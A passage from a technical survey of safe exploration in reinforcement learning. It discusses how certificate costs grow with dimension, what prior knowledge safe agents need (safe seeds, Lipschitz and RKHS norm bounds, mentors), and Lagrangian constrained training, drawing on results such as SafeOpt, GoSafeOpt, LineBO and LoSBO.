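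Lee and colleagues also bound the effect of the network's errors. If $\delta$ is the largest error in the values and $\epsilon$ the largest loss from choosing imperfect actions, the resulting error within one time slice is eventually at most

$$\frac{\epsilon+2\beta\delta}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the step sizes in time and space. With equal steps, $\beta=0.5$ and the bound is four times the sum of the two errors. If the steps in space are nine times smaller than those in time, $\beta=0.9$ and the bound grows to $100\epsilon+180\delta$. But both errors are maxima over all states, and random samples cannot establish a maximum over a space of 40 dimensions.

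The race car's network observes about 16,000 inputs, mostly the pixels of a 128 by 128 map of the car's surroundings. The car itself has only a few state variables, although its safety also depends on the shape of the track. Unlike VSRL, the network estimates safety from the image without an object detector. Feng and colleagues trained it on 20 simulated tracks and used it to correct a badly tuned controller. In 50 trials of 40 seconds each, the car did not collide on familiar or new tracks, while the uncorrected controller crashed in about half of its runs. A small physical car then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision. These results are good evidence that the filter works, but 50 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of almost 6%.

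## Why the cost of a guarantee grows with dimension

Feng and colleagues judged their race car by trial runs because nobody can check every possible image. Even without images, each extra state variable makes a guarantee harder to obtain, for four reasons: there are more states to list, more places to measure, more data to process, and weaker statistical bounds from the same amount of data. Some of these difficulties are unavoidable for any algorithm that starts from the same assumptions, while others result only from how the known algorithms work.

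### Listing the states

A grid with ten points per axis has $10^d$ cells for a system with $d$ state variables. A pendulum, with two variables, needs 100 cells, a system with six needs a million, and a helicopter needs $10^{12}$ if its position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn take three variables each. With eight actions, Moldovan and Abbeel's linear program would grow from 800 unknowns to 8 million and then to 8 trillion. A reachability table for the helicopter would fill 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per cell, and the solver would have to update every cell at every time step. Ten points per axis is also coarse, and using twenty would multiply the table's size by $2^{12}$, or 4,096.

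These figures apply only to algorithms that work through a list, and some safety problems can be solved without one. If the dynamics are linear, for example, engineers can find a Lyapunov function for twelve variables by solving a matrix equation.

Adding states also widens the confidence intervals very little. The intervals of Murali and colleagues must be correct at all states at once, so their proof divides the permitted failure probability among the states, and the number of states appears only inside a logarithm. With 24 nearby readings, going from 400 states to $10^{12}$ makes the noise part of the interval only 1.7 times as wide. But their bound on exploration time is proportional to the number of states. At one reading per second, visiting each of $10^{12}$ states once would take more than 30,000 years.

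### Covering the space with measurements

An algorithm without a grid still has to decide where to measure. Suppose that the safety value changes by at most $L=1$ per unit of distance, and that a measurement finds it 0.2 above the threshold. That measurement certifies every state within a distance of 0.2, which is a ball of radius $r=0.2$. In $d$ dimensions, for even $d$, the volume of the ball is

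$$V_d=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{(d/2)!}\,r^d .$$

A ball of radius 0.2 has a volume $V_d$ of $\pi\times0.2^2=0.126$ in two dimensions, $\frac{\pi^3}{6}\times0.2^6=0.00033$ in six and $\frac{\pi^6}{720}\times0.2^{12}=5.5\times10^{-9}$ in twelve. A cube with sides of length 1 has a volume of 1, so covering it takes at least $1/V_d$ balls. The true number is higher, because the balls overlap and stick out of the cube. One way to cover the cube is to divide it into small cubes that each fit inside a ball, and put a ball around each.

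| Dimensions | Grid cells, ten per axis | Balls needed at least | Balls that certainly suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 million | 3,000 | 118,000 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 180 million | 280 billion |

If every reading is 0.2 and the agent knows nothing about the safety function except $L$, no algorithm can certify the whole cube with fewer measurements than the third column shows. For any state outside all the balls, some safety function is consistent with every reading and with $L$ but falls below the threshold at that state. Doubling the margin to 0.4 divides the minimum number of measurements by $2^d$, which is 4,096 in twelve dimensions. But near the edge of the safe region, the margin and the balls shrink towards zero.

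The agent does not have to certify the whole cube. It can cross a straight corridor of length 1 with about five measurements in any number of dimensions, and a rover that never leaves its safe seed needs none. The large measurement counts apply when the agent does not know which part of the space contains a good policy and may have to search all of it.

### Updating the model

A Gaussian process compares every measurement with every other. To make an exact prediction from $n$ measurements, it must solve $n$ equations with $n$ unknowns, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Ten times as much data therefore takes about a thousand times as long. The dimension matters here only because it increases the amount of data. For 3,000 measurements in six dimensions, the calculation takes about $3\times10^{10}$ operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. For 180 million measurements in twelve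 dimensions, it takes about $6\times10^{24}$ operations, which would take about 185 years at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2024), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, timed SafeOpt as it tuned two controller parameters for a simulated robot arm. After 410 episodes, SafeOpt took more than an hour on a laptop to suggest the next pair of parameters. CoLSafe, the forerunner of CoLSAFE-MDP, took 12.5 seconds but certified a smaller region. Cubic scaling alone does not account for the hour, because $410^3$ is only 69 million operations, which take a fraction of a second. SafeOpt probably spent most of the time evaluating the model for every candidate pair of parameters.

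CoLSafe's weighted average can become slow to compute in high dimensions too. With some preparation of the data, its computing time grows as $(\log n)^d$ for $n$ measurements in $d$ dimensions. For 10,000 measurements in six dimensions, this is about 610,000, ignoring constants, so adding up the 10,000 terms directly would be faster.

The cubic computing time comes from exact calculation, and approximations can reduce it. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) note in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* that sparse approximations, which summarise the data with fewer points, are much faster and keep regret bounds of the same order. These approximations do not reduce the number of measurements the agent has to take.

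### How much a measurement can teach

Most proofs for Gaussian processes express the need for data through the maximum information gain, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, defined for $N$ measurements as

$$\gamma_N=\max_{|A|=N}\ \tfrac12\log\det\big(I+\sigma^{-2}K_A\big).$$

Here $A$ is a set of $N$ places to measure, $K_A$ is the matrix of kernel similarities between them, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The result is the largest reduction in uncertainty that $N$ measurements can achieve.

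Suppose $\sigma=0.1$ and every point has a similarity of 1 with itself. One measurement then has a gain of 2.31. Two measurements have a gain of 4.62 if they are at distant points, but only 2.65 if they are at the same point. In one or two dimensions, measurements soon crowd together and each new one adds little. In many dimensions there is room to keep them far apart, so the total gain keeps rising.

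For the squared-exponential kernel, the smooth kernel in the earlier helicopter example, Srinivas and colleagues proved that $\gamma_N$ grows no faster than $(\log N)^{d+1}$, up to a constant factor. Vakili and colleagues cite earlier lower bounds showing that it grows at least as fast as $(\log N)^d$, so the exponent does increase with the dimension. For 10,000 measurements, ignoring constants, $(\log N)^{d+1}$ is about 7,200 in three dimensions and 610,000 in five.

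The second figure, 610,000, is far larger than $N$, so the bound is valid but too loose to be useful. In the example above, each measurement can add at most 2.31, so 10,000 measurements can add at most about 23,000. Ignoring constants, $(\log N)^{d+1}$ falls below $N$ only after about 5,500 measurements in three dimensions, 24 million in five and $1.6\times10^{22}$ in twelve. These figures illustrate how the bound grows, but they do not predict how much data a particular task needs, which also depends on the constants.

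A larger information gain makes it harder to certify states as safe because it widens the confidence intervals. If the gain were 7,200 after 10,000 measurements, SafeMDP's theorem would require intervals of about 63,000 error bars on each side at $\delta=0.05$. Even if the rover took all 10,000 readings at one spot, the error bar would be only about a hundred times smaller than for a single reading, so the rover could certify almost nothing. The number of episodes in the theorem of As and colleagues also depends on the information gain.

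In practice, most algorithms use a fixed width that the designer chooses. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) points out that this greatly weakens their guarantees, and that the information gain is hard to compute.

Smoother functions need less data. Srinivas and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret, the loss compared with always choosing the best option, for learners that know only a Lipschitz constant. Vakili and colleagues cite another for the Matérn kernel, which has a smoothness parameter $\nu$ and allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. Under these bounds, the average regret over $N$ measurements in $d$ dimensions can shrink no faster than $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ in the first case and $N^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$ in the second. The table shows how many times more measurements it takes to halve each bound when $\nu=2.5$.

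| Dimensions | Lipschitz constant only | Matérn kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 6 | 256 | 21 |
| 12 | 16,384 | 111 |

These bounds hold for every possible algorithm. They apply to optimisation without a safety constraint, but adding one cannot make the worst case easier, since the constraint may exclude nothing. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) finds the same pattern in upper bounds for a wider range of kernels. The known algorithms do better on smoother functions and can perform very poorly when the dimension is high and the function is rough.

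### Why ordinary deep learning can cope

Deep networks can learn from images made up of thousands of numbers without $10^{1000}$ examples because they do not have to be right everywhere. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that overestimates an action tries it, receives a poor reward and corrects the estimate. Its errors in places it never visits do not matter. A safety certificate, however, has to be correct everywhere the agent might go, before the first visit.

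Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved how far apart these two standards can be. They study ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, with $d$ inputs, $L$ layers of up to $3d$ units each and weights bounded by $c$. Suppose an algorithm must be able to reconstruct any such network from samples of its output, with an error of at most 1/1024 at every input. It then needs at least

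$$2^d\cdot c^{dL}\cdot(3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples. For 15 inputs, 7 layers and $c=2$, this is more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Choosing each sample in light of the earlier ones does not help. If only the average error has to be small, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with $d$.

The difference arises because a small network can represent a function that is flat everywhere except for one narrow spike. In twelve dimensions, a spike that spans a tenth of each axis fills a trillionth of the cube. Random samples will almost certainly miss it, and missing it hardly changes the average error. But if the helicopter crashes in that region, a certificate that misses it is wrong.

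Large local errors also occur in ordinary training. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function with a single input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. If this function measured safety, a designer would have to find the largest error and then add a margin of that size to every prediction.

The theorem concerns learning a function from samples, so it does not prove that safe exploration with neural networks is impossible. It also covers every network of a given size, including ones with spikes that may never occur in a real machine. Berner and colleagues point out that polynomials and some other functions can be recovered accurately everywhere from a moderate number of samples. A designer who knows more about the safety function may therefore not need exponentially many samples.

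### Directions that do not matter

A guarantee requires fewer measurements if most variables are known to have no effect. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) defines the effective dimension of a function as the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains all its variation. Moving at right angles to that subspace leaves the function unchanged. If a helicopter's safety depended on only two of its twelve variables, one measurement would certify every state with similar values of those two, whatever the other ten were, and the minimum number of measurements would fall from 180 million to 8.

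A certificate can use this only if the designer knows which two variables matter or the agent can find out safely. If the agent ignores a variable that matters, it will certify unsafe states. In VSRL, the designers chose to base the safety check on the positions of a few objects.

A simple model can also make high dimensions manageable. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian linear regression, which is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, to optimise functions of 60 to 6,000 variables. With a geometric transformation that stops the search from always heading for the boundary, this model performed as well as the best specialised methods. Its computing time grows linearly with the amount of data, which made it possible to use more than 20,000 observations in a search for molecules.

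None of this came with a safety guarantee. An optimiser can benefit from a linear model that is wrong in detail, as long as the model leads it to better options, but a safety certificate based on the same model would fail wherever the true safety function curves below the threshold.

### Searching along lines

Kirschner and colleagues developed LineBO, which turns one search in many dimensions into a series of searches in one dimension. Starting from the best point so far, it picks a random direction and optimises along the line through that point. It then moves to the best point on the line and picks a new direction. The safe version uses SafeOpt for each search. SafeOpt depends on a grid, which Kirschner and colleagues consider hard to use in more than three dimensions, but the grid for a line has only one. Every evaluation has SafeOpt's guarantee, under the same assumptions.

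How quickly LineBO finds the best point depends on the effective dimension $d_e$, which the algorithm does not need to know. After $K$ random lines, the error is on the order of $(1/K)^{2/(d_e-1)}$, plus the error allowed in each line search. Halving the first term takes 1.4 times as many lines if $d_e=2$, about 45 times as many if $d_e=12$, and about 740,000 times as many if $d_e=40$. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge that a global bound of this kind cannot avoid exponential growth in $d_e$.

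Their bound is much better near a local optimum where the function is shaped like a bowl. With a squared-exponential kernel, the expected error there after $T$ evaluations is at most on the order of $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log T/T}$. Ignoring the logarithm, going from 2 to 40 parameters then takes about 8,000 times as many evaluations for the same accuracy. This growth is large, but it is polynomial in the dimension rather than exponential.

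The safe version can miss good options that SafeOpt would find. If the safe region is U-shaped and the search starts in one arm, a straight line to the other arm passes through unsafe points, so the search cannot cross in one step, whereas SafeOpt can follow the bend. This problem does not arise when the safe region is convex, because the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

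Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to tune SwissFEL, a Swiss machine that produces X-ray pulses from accelerated electrons. Experts selected between 5 and 40 of its parameters to tune. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulses had more energy than with the experts' previous setting. The safe version kept the pulse energy above a required minimum to protect the machine's users from a weak beam. A limit on electron losses would have been a more serious safety test, but the system for monitoring them was not available at the time. Kirschner and colleagues report a single run with all 40 parameters.

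*BOIDS* (2024) reports that LineBO has strong theory but is no longer competitive with newer methods for high-dimensional optimisation, possibly because its random directions waste evaluations. The BOIDS method instead learns its directions from the data.

### Searching controllers instead of states

Dimension is less of an obstacle if the algorithm searches over the parameters of a controller, since a machine with many state variables may need only a few parameters. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a robot arm with seven joints. It describes the state of the arm's tip by six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and tunes two parameters in the simplest task. A grid with ten values per axis has a million cells for the state but only 100 for the parameters.

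SafeOpt can search over such parameters, but it cannot cross from one safe region to another if unsafe settings lie between them. GoSafe, which preceded GoSafeOpt, can cross, but it has to explore a grid of states as well as parameters, which Sukhija and colleagues say becomes difficult beyond three state variables. GoSafeOpt crosses without a grid of states by alternating between two stages.

In the first stage it runs SafeOpt on the parameters. Whenever a safe controller runs, the algorithm stores each state $x_s$ that the robot passes through, together with the controller's parameters $a_s$. Since the controller was safe from that state onwards, it can serve as a backup policy there, however the robot arrives. In the second stage, GoSafeOpt tries a controller that it has not certified and watches the state. It lets the controller continue only while some stored pair satisfies

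$$l(a_s)\;\ge\;L_x\big(\lVert x-x_s\rVert+\Xi\big)$$

for every constraint. Here $l(a_s)$ is the lower bound on the stored controller's safety margin, $L_x$ is a Lipschitz constant and $\Xi$ is the farthest the state can move before the next check. With a margin of 0.5, $L_x=2$ and $\Xi=0.05$, the robot must stay within 0.2 of a stored state. If it strays farther, the backup takes over. If the trial ends without a backup, the new controller joins the safe set and the first stage starts again from there.

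Each comparison with a stored state takes time proportional to the number of state variables, so the check is fast enough for a real robot. But the coverage argument still applies. The stored states lie along the paths of earlier runs, and in a space with many dimensions a new controller can easily leave their neighbourhood. When it does, GoSafeOpt remains safe, but it interrupts more trials and learns less from them.

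In the task with two parameters, GoSafeOpt found a second safe region that SafeOpt could not reach, and its best controller was within 0.007 of the optimum from a full grid search. On average, 99.9% of its evaluations were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. In a harder task with seven state variables and four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe evaluations in 20 runs, while a method that permits unsafe trials averaged more than 15 per run. On the real arm, with three parameters, GoSafeOpt completed three runs of 50 trials each without a violation.

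The proof requires every episode to start from the same known state, although Sukhija and colleagues describe an extension to varying starts. It also requires a constraint that applies at each moment, such as a minimum distance from a wall. A limit on total cost would not work, because the costs before and after the switch to the backup can each be within the limit while their sum exceeds it.

Searching over parameters also restricts what the robot can learn. Four parameters can be enough to adjust a controller that engineers have already designed, but a neural network policy has thousands of weights, and searching over them raises the grid and coverage problems again. Sukhija and colleagues do not address very high-dimensional parameter spaces, and Wendl and colleagues describe safe Bayesian optimisation, the family to which SafeOpt belongs, as limited to a few parameters. This is a judgement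 about existing algorithms and does not prove that a larger policy cannot have a certificate.

### Knowing part of the dynamics

The agent needs fewer measurements if it already knows how the machine moves. For example, the rovers of SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP only have to learn about the ground, which depends on two coordinates. Partial knowledge, such as the rough model that Berkenkamp and colleagues start from, can also help.

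Suppose engineers know a helicopter's dynamics except for a steady wind that varies from place to place. The unknown function then has three inputs instead of twelve. With the same margin and Lipschitz constant, covering the unit cube takes at least 30 measurements instead of 180 million. This works only if the wind depends on position alone. If it also changes over time, a flight certified using yesterday's measurements may be unsafe today.

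Knowing the dynamics does not shorten the planning, because the helicopter has twelve state variables and a planner that lists its states still has to fill a table of $10^{12}$ cells.

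## What the agent must be told before it starts

Knowing part of the dynamics reduces the number of measurements an agent needs, but an agent that has to be safe from its first step needs some prior knowledge before it takes any. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent chooses between two actions, and which one is wrong depends on which of two possible worlds it is in. If it picks the first action with probability $p$, it goes wrong with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, so no algorithm can do better than 50% in both. A helicopter in the air cannot avoid such a choice by waiting, because it falls if nobody controls it.

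In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) makes the same point about constrained MDPs and therefore gives the agent a safe baseline policy.

### Why curiosity is fatal

An agent that survives its first step still has to decide how much to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that exploring enough to become optimal everywhere is eventually fatal, with one exception. Their environments never restart, and they need not be MDPs, since what happens next may depend on the entire history. The only restriction is that the probabilities must be computable.

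An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap only has to do as well as possible inside the trap. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets this standard.

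The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent presses a red button three times and then never again. A second environment could be identical except that the fourth press brings maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class. Since the agent never presses a fourth time, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment it passes up maximal reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of presses.

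If every press has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ presses is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero. The exception is when destruction becomes "inaccessible", meaning that the agent no longer keeps encountering recognisable situations in which some course of action would have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, and it would not suit a robot in a well-built enclosure either.

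The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that yields near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, are doomed even without this assumption.

The theorem depends much more on the breadth of the class. A designer who tells the agent that the button works the same way every time has excluded the world in which the fourth press produces a miracle, and the proof no longer applies. An agent can also give up on being optimal in every world. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a prior probability of one half of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until an unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, a single try raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the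 agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another try is not worth the lost reward. An agent that stops there will miss a reward that begins at step 200, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets a mentor act and learns from the result. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, the amount it can learn is limited, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among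 the possibilities Mentee considers from the start.

In a test on a 10 by 10 grid, each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is safe only in how it explores, and it can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs and those beliefs are wrong.

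An agent that rarely asks a mentor for help may not be able to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) for an agent that sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and chooses between two actions. They divide the interval into sections, say 10,000. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the other has a risk of catastrophe that rises to 1 in 20,000 at the centre. The agent can't infer which action is safe in one section from the mentor's answers about others. If it asks about 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest, its chance of surviving a million steps is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm that asks less and less often and becomes almost as safe as the mentor. It works if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class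 that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless.

In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that must also collect reward, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. In $n$ dimensions, their bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is 100,000 questions in two dimensions and 588,000 in twelve.

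### What the proofs assume

An agent that cannot ask for guidance must be told in advance what is safe. Most proofs start from a safe seed, a set of states assumed to be safe. Murali and colleagues note that without a seed, the agent cannot certify any state as safe at the start, so nothing constrains its first action. If the designer supplies a seed that is actually dangerous, the agent may fail before it has learned anything.

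In a constrained MDP, the agent's initial safe knowledge is a policy, which usually has to stay strictly below the constraint budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent given such a policy can avoid all violations with high probability. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, the paper guarantees only that the total violation stays bounded.

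The gap between the budget and the known policy's cost limits how much the agent can explore. If the budget is 25, the known policy costs 20 per episode, and an untested policy could cost up to 200, the agent can run the untested policy in 2.7% of episodes, chosen at random. The average cost per episode is then at most $0.973\times20+0.027\times200$, which is just under 25. If the known policy used the whole budget, the agent could never try a policy that might cost more.

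The agent must also be able to measure how safe it is. In the island task of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent receives the value of its safety constraint. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that in reality nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one has happened. A rover that knows only that it has not sunk cannot tell whether it is on solid rock or on ground barely firm enough to hold it. It has to assume the ground is barely firm enough, so the Lipschitz test cannot certify any neighbouring square as safe.

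The agent cannot reach safe regions that are not connected to the seed. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) guarantees only that the agent will find the best option within the set it can reach safely from the seed. *BOATS* (2024) gives an example with a single parameter that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and again from 12.5 to 15. The best setting is 14, but SafeOpt starts in the lower region and never reaches the upper one.

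More data would not let a Lipschitz certificate cross this gap. If a measurement at 9 certified the setting 14, it would also certify everything in between, including the unsafe settings, so a correct certificate cannot include 14. The agent remains safe but loses reward. The backup policies of *GoSafe* (2021) and GoSafeOpt can get the agent across such gaps, but only if the danger develops gradually. They would not help with a single dose of a drug, which cannot be interrupted once the patient has taken it.

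Many proofs also assume that the system returns to a known starting point after each episode. A policy that is safe from that point may not be safe from the state in which the last episode ended, perhaps with a half-empty battery. Without resets, the agent needs a safety certificate for every state it might be in, and one irreversible mistake affects all later episodes.

### The constants are hard to know

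The remaining assumption is a bound on how sharply the safety function can vary, usually a Lipschitz constant or an RKHS norm bound. The agent certifies unsafe states as safe if the bound is too low, and it may be unable to leave its initial safe set if the bound is too high.

The RKHS norm is the harder of the two to interpret. Take a function made of bumps with the shape of the kernel $k$, centred at points $x_i$ and scaled by $a_i$. Its norm is given by

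$$\lVert f\rVert_k^2=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,a_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

If the bumps are far apart and the kernel gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, one bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, and $n$ such bumps have a norm of $3\sqrt n$. To bound the norm, a designer would need to know roughly how many bumps the whole space contains, including the parts nobody has visited. With room for ten bumps along each axis, the norm could be 30 in two dimensions and 3 million in twelve. The confidence intervals widen in proportion, since the bound $B$ on the norm is one of the terms that determine how many error bars wide they are.

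In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a fixed interval width instead. To test whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 measurements per run.

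| Method | Never started exploring | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, two error bars | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

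Even when its bound was the correct norm, SafeOpt could not start in almost a third of runs. With a bound twice as high, it could not start in more than two thirds. A designer who guesses high to be safe may therefore get an agent that does nothing. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as that safety depends on a norm bound.

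LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, still uses a Gaussian process to choose where to measure, but it certifies options using only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement error. If both are correct, it is always safe, not just with high probability, but it lacks SafeOpt's proof that the agent will explore everything it can safely reach. A Lipschitz constant also has an advantage over a norm because an engineer can relate it to a physical rate of change.

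In the experiments, LoSBO received a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function, with 10% added, but nobody has that function in a real application. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating the constant during the run, because the measurements needed to estimate it must already be safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from data anyway. Their algorithm has the same aim as the earlier *PACSBO* (2024) but adds a proof of safety. After each measurement, it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, computes their norms and picks a value near the highest. A neural network's estimate can raise this value but never lower it. In tests on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the algorithm underestimated the norm of two. Tokmak and colleagues allowed a failure probability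 of 10% for the norm and 1% for the confidence intervals, so the theorem guarantees safety with only about 89% probability.

They also tested the algorithm on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and the four-legged Ant. They trained a policy in a simulator, changed the environment, for example by adding wind, and had the algorithm learn a correction to the policy's actions, made up of one to eight numbers. It improved the reward in all six tasks without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when the guess for the norm was low, and was mostly too cautious or stopped early when the guess was high. The new algorithm also safely completed 30 iterations of tuning two controller settings on a real pendulum.

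The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution found in nature, so their method still imposes a prior. The 200 test functions were themselves random sums of kernel bumps, so the low error rate is little evidence of how the method would perform on a machine whose safety function is smooth wherever the agent has measured but drops sharply elsewhere.

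### When distance says little about danger

A Lipschitz constant is useful only if similar inputs are about equally safe. This is plausible for positions and speeds, but much less so for camera images. Suppose an image has 100 by 100 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 10, while a thin wire in the flight path that changes 30 pixels by 0.5 moves it only 2.7.

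If the helicopter has 2 metres to spare in the original image and none in the image with the wire, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 0.73 metres per unit of distance. From the original image, the agent can then certify only images within a distance of 2.7, so it cannot certify the image of the same clear path under a cloud. A fainter wire would shrink this distance.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical version in their later paper. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that records only size puts a safe case next to a dangerous one. Their agent does not need to know explicitly an encoding that keeps such cases apart, but it must be able to measure how far a new case is from familiar ones under that encoding, which they describe as far from trivial. A neural network could learn an encoding from images, but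 the certificate would then depend on whether the network had separated safe from dangerous cases before the agent acts.

### Getting the prior from data or a simulator

Designers often don't have to guess these things from scratch. Vignola and colleagues start from a model of the dynamics built from recorded data or a simulator, and the agent learns only how reality differs from it. This difference may be much simpler than the full dynamics. Their proof requires a known bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of the difference, and at least one policy that stays within the budget by some margin under all dynamics in the resulting error band.

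If $B$ is too large, there may be no policy that qualifies, and the agent cannot start. If $B$ is too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the band, and a policy that looks safe in the simulator can fail on the real machine. In their control tasks, Tokmak and colleagues found that the simulator-trained policy was still safe after the environment changed, but they had chosen the changes themselves.

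The bound on the simulator's error is again an RKHS norm, the kind of number that Fiedler and colleagues could not derive from engineering knowledge. The bound has to hold for every state and action, but recorded data can show the error only where someone has already operated the machine. Flight logs from calm days, for example, don't show how large the error is in a storm.

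## Deep reinforcement learning with constraints, corrections and critics

Most safety methods built on deep neural networks do not need the Lipschitz constants and norm bounds that certificates require. They can train a robot with a hundred state variables, or one whose only input is camera images. But they offer safety only after training, or only to the extent that a network's estimates are accurate.

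### Charging for cost

One way to train a network within a cost budget is to have the agent maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, so primal-dual, or Lagrangian, methods adjust it during training. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

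After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the current policy, $d$ is the budget and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent's best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ has an expected cost of $\max(0, 100-50\lambda)$. The cost equals the budget when $\lambda=1.5$, but the algorithm starts at $\lambda=0$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the first update raises $\lambda$ to $0.01\times(100-25)=0.75$.

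| Round | Price, $\alpha=0.01$ | Cost | Price, $\alpha=0.035$ | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 62.5 | 2.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 43.8 | 1.75 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 34.4 | 1.31 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 29.7 | 1.64 | 18.0 |

With the smaller step, every policy exceeds the budget, and the excess halves each round. With the larger step, the penalty overshoots and the agent becomes too cautious. The penalty then falls too far, and the fourth policy is over budget again. The penalty rises only after a policy has exceeded the budget, so violations during training are part of how the method works. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to meet the cost budget.

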